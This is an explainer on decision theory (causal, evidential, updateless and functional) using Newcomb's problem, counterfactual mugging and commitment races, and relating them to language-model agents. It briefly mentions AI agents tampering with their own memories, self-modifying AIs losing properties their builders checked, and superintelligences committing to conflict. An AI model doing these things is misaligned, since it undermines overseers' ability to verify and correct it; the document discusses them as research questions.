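# Updateless and functional decision theory, and whether they apply to language-model agents

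## What problem were updateless and functional decision theory meant to solve?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are rules for choosing rationally among options, given an agent's beliefs and values. Both are meant for agents that can be copied, predicted or simulated. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function runs. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, developed the two theories from about 2009 because they were dissatisfied with the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. Each of the standard theories seems to lead to bad choices in some cases where a choice is correlated with something it does not cause. Such cases are rare and strange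 for people but ordinary for computer programs.

### Expected utility, and two meanings of "if"

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If I am going to pass, the student reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if I am going to fail it is wasted too, so I may as well not bother. The mistake is to forget that studying raises the chance of passing. Suppose that passing is worth 10, that studying costs 2, and that the chance of passing is 80% with study and 30% without. Then:

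- EU(study) = 0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (0 − 2) = 6
- EU(don't study) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

So the student should study. But "the chance of passing *if* I study" can mean the chance given studying as evidence, or the chance that studying would bring about. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first result doesn't cause the second. An act can likewise be evidence for an outcome without causing it.

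Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts all of the evidence. It ranks an act *a* by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the value of each, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent would give to *o* on learning that it had done *a*. In effect the agent picks the act it would be gladdest to hear it had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only effects:

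EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, sets the act to *a* directly, recomputes everything downstream of the act, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT has other formulations, which agree with this one in the cases below. The choice of formula makes no difference for the student, because studying and passing are correlated only to the extent that studying causes passing.

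### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the case that divided decision theorists, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if it expected the chooser to take only that box ("one-boxing"), or left it empty if it expected the chooser to take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has since gone away.

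| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT, taking one box is excellent news about what is inside it:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For CDT the contents are fixed, so box B has some probability *p* of being full and the choice cannot move it:

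- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is. The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone can invent a problem that does that. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that set out FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) grant the general point. A predictor could pay only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take this as an argument for choosing alphabetically. But they reply that the payout in Newcomb's problem depends only on what the chooser decides, not on how, so anyone who predictably takes one box can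 get the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can also concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while insisting that the act itself is a mistake. For someone designing an agent, and so choosing its dispositions, this concedes much of the one-boxers' case. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

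The statistician Radford Neal defends CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He describes predictors that people could actually build, which exploit statistical patterns and are right often enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. He argues that taking both boxes is plainly right in these cases. Near-perfect prediction, on his account, would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, a chooser could then not tell whether it was the real one or the simulated one. Its choice might therefore *cause* the predictor to fill the box, so CDT itself favours one-boxing. This argument depends on the simulated chooser caring how much money the real one takes home.

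### The twin prisoner's dilemma

It is also no help in a case with no predictor. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they think alike, step for step. Each cares only about their own payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the twin cooperates. A CDT agent holds *q* fixed and finds that cooperating is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, while defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the twin does. Both twins reason this way and defect, so each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have got if both had cooperated.

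An EDT agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's. If the two choices match 99% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and defecting has one of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time. Philosophers noticed early on that each player faces Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the contents of the box.

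The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the causal view that defecting is not a mistake. On this view, cooperating is evidence that the other twin will cooperate but does nothing to bring that about, since the two have no contact. Neal also favors defecting. The intuition that defecting is a mistake is strongest when the twins are exact copies of one deterministic program and receive identical inputs. Barring a malfunction, they must then make the same choice, yet every comparison in the argument for defecting involves an outcome in which they choose differently. The case for cooperating weakens as the twins become less alike.

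### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the standard reason for doubting EDT, which might otherwise look like the winner. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If we assume for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, then under EDT refraining is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and smoking is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends refraining. But refraining does not change whether the agent has the lesion, so a CDT agent smokes and is $1,000 better off either way.

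The smoking example tends to confuse readers because smoking really does cause cancer. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses chewing gum instead. A gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but hearing that a friend had started chewing it would be alarming because it would suggest that the friend carries the gene.

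Defenders of EDT have a reply, the "tickle" defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells worked out in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably works by making people want to smoke. An agent who notices the want (the tickle) has already had the bad news, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it:

P(cancer | urge, smoke) = P(cancer | urge, don't smoke)

With the correlation gone, EDT recommends smoking. But the same reasoning leads an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires well enough to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because those beliefs and desires lie behind both its choice and the prediction. The defence also assumes that agents can tell what drives their choices, and critics have objected that many cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the defence can fail when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. This could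 plausibly be true of a program whose developers can inspect it.

### Timeless decision theory

The agent that wins the most money would take one box, cooperate with its twin, and smoke. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the distinction between the two theories in 1978, held that no rational agent could consistently one-box and smoke, because in both cases a background fact that the act cannot change settles who gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the cases differ by asking whether a CDT agent would bind itself in advance. It would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its prediction, because the commitment causes the box to be filled, but it would decline to commit to not smoking, because that causes nothing useful. The cases differ because the predictor's forecast comes from a model of the agent's reasoning, and the lesion contains no such model.

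Timeless decision theory (TDT) was Yudkowsky's first attempt to build that difference into a rule. His example is two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. Someone who has checked every transistor in both but has not done the multiplication does not know what the screens will show, yet fully expects them to match. An ordinary causal diagram cannot express this, because it treats the two outputs as independent once the physical state of both machines is known. TDT therefore adds a node for the result of the abstract computation, with arrows to both screens, and treats the agent's own decision as a node of that kind. The agent considers how good the world would be if the computation it is now running returned each possible answer, and returns the best one. A predictor's model of the agent and a twin's brain both depend on this node, so the agent one-boxes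 and cooperates, but the gene does not depend on it, so the agent chews gum. TDT lacked a complete formal statement. It also lacked an account of what it means to suppose that a fixed computation has a different result, a problem that UDT and FDT share.

### Why software makes these cases ordinary

A fair objection to Newcomb's problem is that it doesn't explain how the predictor makes its predictions, so the scenario may not be coherent. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) respond by suggesting that we study AI agents, for which these details can be specified. One can run several copies of a program, erase its memory or read its source code. A copy serves as the program's twin, and running it beforehand predicts what the program will do. If the test run resembles the real situation closely enough, the program cannot tell which of the two it is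 in. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) deals with a case where prediction is limited, in which agents have access to random numbers their simulator cannot foresee. Running a copy of such an agent shows only what it might do.

Kovarik and colleagues analyze a case in which two programs are about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and a device first shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. Programs that have watched a simulation know they are real, so they still defect. But if the simulated programs also watch a simulation, and so on down, with a 1% chance at each level that the device shows no simulation and the players must act at once, then no player can be sure of being real, and most are not. Defecting is advantageous only in reality, because the players one level up see what happens in a simulation and can respond to defection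 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium, and the setup is strategically equivalent to repeating the game with no fixed end. It also allows less attractive equilibria, in which one program extorts the other. The result requires no new decision theory, only that the programs are rational and unsure whether they are real.

Economists have begun to consider the same features. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists ways in which AI agents may differ strategically from people. For example, they might choose their actions based on each other's source code, or tamper with their own memories by not recording something or by leaving messages for their future selves.

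### What a language-model agent is

Most AI agents are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and ordinarily fixed while the model is in use. The model remembers nothing between calls, and it can answer the same question differently the second time. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that one can still regard it as a program, whose output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings. Many separate runs can share one set of weights at once, so, as *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out, ending one need not end the others. It is not obvious which of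 these things a user is dealing with. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware.

To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop in which the model proposes a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Since a model can only produce text, it acts through tools, which are pieces of code that do things like read a file or submit a job. *From Language to Action* (2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which is whatever fits in the prompt, from long-term memory, which is notes or databases stored outside the model. *Phronix* (2026) uses the common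 name "harness" for the software that runs the loop and selects what goes into the prompt at each step. Two instances with identical weights may therefore be working from quite different information if their harnesses give them different prompts.

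## How does updateless decision theory choose?

Updateless decision theory treats a decision as the output of a program, and selects the outputs that would have seemed best before any evidence came in. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 in a LessWrong forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky had been discussing TDT there but had not published it, and Dai decided to build an alternative from the ideas already under discussion.

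### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return its decision as a string Y. Telling it to run S doesn't help it choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

If S returns the string Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. So does any program that instead calls a different routine whose output always matches S's. The physical universe also counts as a very large program, in which S may run in several places, such as the agent's own hardware and a predictor's model of the agent. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its universe keeps a list of candidates. Its utility function assigns a value to each of the ways the candidates might run, which Dai calls their execution histories.

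McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. On receiving X, the agent computes for each possible output

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the Y with the highest total. Here E runs over the possible combinations of execution histories, U(E) is the value of each, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if S returned Y on input X. Dai called M the "mathematical intuition" and simply assumed that the agent has one. This is a large assumption, because M has to handle logical counterfactuals, the what-ifs about a fixed computation's output that TDT also left unexplained.

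Dai's agent doesn't update its beliefs on X. An ordinary agent that sees X sets the probability of every world inconsistent with X to zero and scales up the rest, but Dai's agent keeps its original weights. If a candidate program never calls S with input X, and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return for X, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so it doesn't affect which Y the agent chooses.

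The agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white. Before each draw the agent states the probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The agent's answer after seeing two reds affects its score only in orders of drawing that begin with two reds. In those orders three of the eight remaining balls are red, so the best answer is 3/8, the same answer an updating agent would give. The two kinds of agent choose differently only when the output for one observation also affects worlds in which the agent never makes that observation.

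The version of the theory now in general use, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole policies instead of single outputs. A policy π says what to do for every possible observation, and its value is

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

where P is the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it observed anything. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest value and then, on observing x, does π*(x). The observation plays no part in choosing the policy. The agent uses it only to look up which act the policy prescribes.

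In Newcomb's problem, an agent following this rule takes one box, because a policy of one-boxing is correlated with a full box. The smoking lesion problem is less clear. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an explainer from 2010, argues that a UDT agent smokes, because the lesion could make a difference only by determining part of the agent's code, and UDT assumes that the agent chooses its code from scratch. One otherwise approving reader commented that this reframing seemed like cheating.

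### Counterfactual mugging

CDT and EDT both disagree with UDT about *Counterfactual Mugging*, a case Vladimir Nesov posted in March 2009. Omega, a perfectly honest being that predicts people reliably, has tossed a fair coin. It tells you that the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. It also says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game before, and you will never meet Omega again.

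| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once you know that the coin landed tails, only the tails column seems to matter, and there paying loses $100. A CDT agent refuses because paying causes nothing good. An EDT agent also refuses, because it now gives heads no probability, so paying can't be evidence of a prize in that branch. A UDT agent pays. In Dai's terms, the world-program calls S directly in the tails branch and runs a predictor on S in the heads branch. The outcome in both branches depends on what S returns when told "tails", and the prior gives the branches equal weight.

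Nesov rules out two easy justifications for paying. Omega will not be back, so reputation doesn't matter. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe, so hardly any other version of you collects the money. However, if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of you, a version of Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem applies. If Omega runs the copy only on heads, anyone who hears the request is equally likely to be the copy or the original. Paying is then worth $4,950 on average even to an agent that updates, provided the copy cares about the original's money. UDT also recommends paying, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being unsure whether it is the copy, or on how Omega makes its predictions.

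Refusing looks worse in a symmetric variant. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. An agent whose policy is to pay either way always ends up $9,900 ahead. A CDT agent refuses either way, because paying now does not affect what it would have done on the other result, and so it always gets nothing.

### Why version 1.1 chooses whole policies

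Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, picks the best output for the input the agent received. In early 2010 Dai found a simple case where this rule goes wrong. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

If the copy that sees "1" reasons that returning A would mean the other copy also returns A, then by symmetry returning B would mean the other copy returns B, and both options are worth nothing. If it instead reasons that the other copy would return the opposite letter, both options are worth $10, so it is indifferent and may as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so neither gets the money.

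UDT 1.1 sets the input aside at first and compares the four possible policies:

- A on seeing 1, A on seeing 2: $0 each
- B on seeing 1, B on seeing 2: $0 each
- A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2: $10 each
- B on seeing 1, A on seeing 2: $10 each

Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the third policy, each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, and their choices differ. Some defenders of version 1.0 replied, correctly, that an agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would also get this right, but someone would first have to supply that intuition. The drawback of searching over policies is that there are so many, already 1,024 with two possible acts and ten possible observations.

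The fix also requires the copies to have the same code and preferences. Dai took the example as a warning that reasoning about correlations between choices probably won't produce fair bargains among agents that differ if it is not enough to coordinate two copies of the same agent.

### The argument from self-modification

If an agent that updates hears about Omega's game before the toss, it will want to commit itself to paying, because the commitment is worth $4,950. It could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses, which would make paying the cheaper option. An agent that can rewrite its own code doesn't need a contract. It also can't foresee every game of this kind, so its best rewrite is a general one that makes it follow the policy that is best by its beliefs at the time of the rewrite, whatever it observes later. An agent that makes this change has become updateless with respect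 to those beliefs. Proponents of UDT conclude that one might as well build the agent that way to begin with.

Whether this shows that paying is *rational* depends on an older philosophical dispute. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents who follow standard decision theory into disaster because they can't bind themselves. They argued that this doesn't count against the theory if the agents do badly only when they can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. A defender of updating can also appeal to sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will refuse Omega and plans accordingly, so it never abandons a plan. This makes it consistent in one sense, but it would still accept an offer, before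 the toss, to become a different kind of agent.

Alignment researchers worry that an AI with a reason to rewrite itself may not keep the properties its builders checked. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their properties over time and sketches some positive results for several versions of UDT.

### The cost of relying on a prior

A UDT agent accepts losses in the world it observes in exchange for gains in worlds it has ruled out, and it uses its prior to weigh one against the other. Abram Demski, a longtime researcher of the theory, asks what the agent should do if Omega returns a week later with the same request about the *same* coin toss. The prior still gives heads a 50% chance, so the agent pays again. After a year of weekly visits, it has paid $5,200 over a coin it knew all along had landed tails.

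The prior also has to cover predictors that the agent never meets. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. The updateless agent has to use the value of *p* from before it met anyone, so No-mega still affects its choice once Omega is standing in front of it, though most people would say it shouldn't. This is harmless if the prior is sensible, but an agent with a foolish prior can't use what it observes to correct it.

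A prior can also omit something that matters because the agent has never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include it and then reconsider its commitments using the revised prior. Learning how a coin landed would not count as a new possibility, so this agent still pays Omega. This is one of an unlimited number of compromises between updating on everything and updating on nothing, which differ in the kinds of information the agent ignores.

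People seem to have values that refer to "me", and these cause a different problem for UDT. Suppose a selfish person is about to be copied, and each copy will be able to gain $10 by making the other lose $100. Before the copying, the person could turn out to be either copy, so they want both to refrain. Afterwards, each copy would like the $10 for itself. Such agents therefore want to bind their future selves, which UDT was supposed to make unnecessary. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says that UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming it away, since its utility function is defined over the histories of whole worlds and cannot mark one copy as "me".

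### Being updateless about mathematics

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit is as unsure about it as about a coin toss, so by the same argument it should commit to paying. To keep that commitment without help, the agent must keep acting on the odds it assigned before calculating the digit. This is called logical updatelessness, and nobody knows how to achieve it in general.

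All thinking consists of calculations. As Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), thinking for longer is therefore a kind of updating, so it is unclear how long an updateless agent should think before it fixes its policy. A later version, UDT 2, lets the agent decide this as it goes along. To decide well, the agent must at least know how poor its early beliefs are. But logical induction, which Demski considered the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after only a little thought.

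Updating on calculations has its own drawback, as a problem called "agent simulates predictor" shows. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser has far more computing power than the predictor. The chooser can work out exactly what the predictor did, and once it treats that as a settled fact, it takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the chooser, but it can foresee that the chooser will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The chooser gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that predictably took one box would have got $1,000,000.

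### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. A UDT agent does well against an opponent that reacts to what it learns, because the agent adopts the policy of going straight no matter what, and the opponent discovers this and swerves. When two UDT agents meet, each tries to make the other react to its policy.

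Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1, crashing −10, and both swerving 0. If *q* is the probability that the other driver swerves, going straight is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *q*), so going straight is better whenever *q* is above 90%. If two agents each have a prior of 95% that the other will swerve, both will commit to going straight, which is the correct choice by each agent's own prior, and they will crash.

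Agents can't safely wait and think before committing, because an agent that thinks hard about its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed, and then its best reply is to give way. It therefore has a motive to commit before it finds out. The advantage goes to whoever commits first in the order of reasoning, and clock time is only a rough guide to that order. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Even two well-intentioned AIs might end up at war when they meet, if each had resolved years earlier to punish anyone who makes unfair demands but they used slightly different formulas for a fair division.

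In February 2024 Martín Soto brought these difficulties together in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He was responding to a motto he had heard in discussions of conflict between advanced AIs, that superintelligences would avoid one problem or another because they would "just be updateless". His main claim is that every agent faces a trade-off. If it lets its actions depend on a piece of information, it can respond better to the facts, but others can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, it keeps its bargaining position but may act on a mistake. An agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

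The right balance depends on an agent's prior, so agents with different priors will choose different balances. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would converge on the same high degree of updatelessness. He was also unsure whether competition would favour updateless agents. They bet heavily on their priors being right, like gamblers who maximize their average winnings and eventually go broke, but agents that update may lose their resources to bullies.

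Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. He takes learning to mean responding to news as one's past self would have wanted, and an agent that does this never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as "scared" of information had been a caricature. The trade-off he meant concerns whether to let an *action* depend on the information, and it remains however much the agent knows. This seems right to me about the Chicken example, where neither driver benefits from not looking, and they crash because each had decided what to do regardless of what it saw.

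Yudkowsky had also argued that commitment races trap only agents that give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $10 or both get nothing, and one insists on $6. The other, who thinks $5 is fair, can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so insisting gains nothing, and the two still usually reach a deal. Dai doubted that anyone knew how to turn this strategy into a general decision theory. The strategy also works less well when the agents disagree about what is fair, since each then loses some deals by rejecting offers the other considers reasonable. Soto doubts that greater intelligence will settle such disagreements by itself. A Go player who improves will beat humans more easily but won't find it any easier to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining with equally capable agents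 may be more like playing the copy.

Another reply to Soto was that agents should update on their calculations and be updateless only about their observations. Thinking would then never leave an agent worse off by its own judgment, and the agent would still pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. Soto objected that calculations and observations can't be sharply separated, and that other agents might not limit their updatelessness in the same way. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offers a more confident solution, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

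### What Dai thinks is still unsolved

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Dai suggested that its proponents might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realized, rather than as a clear advance. The open problems Dai lists include selfish values, commitment races and logical updatelessness.

One question is how an agent should reason about its own place in the world. Suppose a fair coin decides whether there will be one copy of you (heads) or two (tails), and each copy may buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should think tails has a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. A UDT agent can decide what to pay without settling this. If it cares about the total winnings of its copies, it will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket, and if it cares about their average winnings,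 it will pay up to 50 cents. Dai asks whether it is correct to turn a dispute about probability into a difference in preferences, and where such preferences are supposed to come from.

Another involves a large group in which nine in ten agents follow TDT or UDT, the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs given earlier for the twins. The TDT and UDT agents cooperate, because the other player probably follows TDT or UDT too, and they average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A CDT agent in this group would have good reason to avoid becoming a UDT agent or handing its decisions to one. Dai asks what the result implies, without concluding that UDT is wrong. More generally, he finds game theory among UDT agents more confusing than anything CDT agents face.

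UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes its correlation with other agents a well-defined mathematical question. People can't do this, and Dai asks how they should reason about such correlations. The remaining problem is how to define logical counterfactuals, and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions when used in the formula. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems.

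## How does functional decision theory choose, and what do philosophers object to?

Functional decision theory (FDT) restates the ideas behind TDT and UDT in a form that philosophers can compare with CDT. Both FDT and CDT evaluate an option by changing one thing in a model of the world and working out what else would change. CDT changes the agent's physical act, while FDT changes the output of the function the agent computes to decide, along with everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of the agent.

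### The decision function as a node

FDT tracks a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between the two distant calculators in Yudkowsky's example for TDT, whose displays match because both depend on the same multiplication. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down what one calculator shows, the note depends on the display, since a different display would have led to a different note. Correlation alone isn't enough. If both calculators happen to be pink, the second would still have been pink if the first had been green.

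A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like the second calculator. FDT represents this by keeping TDT's node for the computation. In the diagram for Newcomb's problem, a node F stands for the output of the agent's decision function. One arrow runs from F to the agent's act, and another runs from F to the prediction, which settles what is in box B. For an agent that has observed x, the three theories rank acts as follows:

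- EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) · U(o)
- FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

EDT conditions on the act, so it keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. CDT sets the act directly, which cuts the arrow from F to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT sets F(x) and then recomputes both the act and the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, F affects smoking but not cancer, so an FDT agent smokes.

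An agent that knows it follows FDT will be nearly sure that it will take only box B and that box B is full. By FDT's reasoning, it should still leave the other box, because to consider taking both, it has to suppose that F returns "two boxes", and under that supposition box B is probably empty.

The formulas also differ in that CDT and EDT use the observation x to revise the agent's probabilities, while FDT uses x only to pick which node to set, such as F(full) or F(empty), and leaves the probabilities at their prior values. An FDT agent can therefore consider outcomes in which it would have seen something else. This makes FDT updateless, and by this formula an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging, as a UDT agent does.

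Demski says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories that includes UDT, and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. The two can still differ. The formula above chooses one act at a time, like Dai's original rule, so it fails in Dai's case of the two numbered copies, who need to choose different letters. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, and left it out only to keep the exposition simple. UDT, as usually written, also conditions on the policy, while FDT intervenes on a diagram, so FDT has a definite answer to the smoking lesion and UDT's answer is disputed. To use FDT, though, somebody has to supply the diagram. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows that leave F.

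### XOR blackmail

FDT handles the smoking lesion, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem because it requires agents who don't know their own desires and is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares use XOR blackmail to argue against EDT instead.

Suppose you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. The rumour has a 1% chance of being true. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether you have termites and predicts how you would respond to a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and says they sent it only because exactly one of two things is true (logicians call this "XOR"): either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. The letter arrives. Should you pay?

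| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on getting the letter | Letter comes, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter comes, lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Paying never gets rid of termites and only adds a fee in the years when the house has none. But an EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that if it pays, it certainly has no termites and loses $1,000, and if it refuses, it certainly has them and loses $1,000,000. So it pays, and anyone who can predict it can keep collecting. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the agent pays even if it knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly.

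CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, for different reasons. A CDT agent with an infested house believes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and it would have lost another $1,000. That would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent believes that if it had paid, the letter would not have come.

The example is an objection to EDT combined with updating, more than to the use of evidence as such. An agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived, and judged policies purely as evidence, would also refuse to pay. At that point, a policy of paying provides no evidence about termites, and the table gives that policy's expected costs.

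Yudkowsky and Soares have a matching case against CDT, adapted from Gibbard and Harper. Death, a perfect predictor, tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Since Death will be wherever he goes, he should save his money and stay. A CDT agent can't settle on either option. If it expects to stay, it concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that fleeing would save it, but once it expects to flee, it wants to stay. On one proposal, it ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay. If it is then offered a truly random coin that Death can't predict, for $1, it declines. Tossing the coin would give it a 50% chance of living, but it already treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it sees no benefit in the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented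 the argument for FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Many causal theorists don't accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

### Paying after the benefit has arrived

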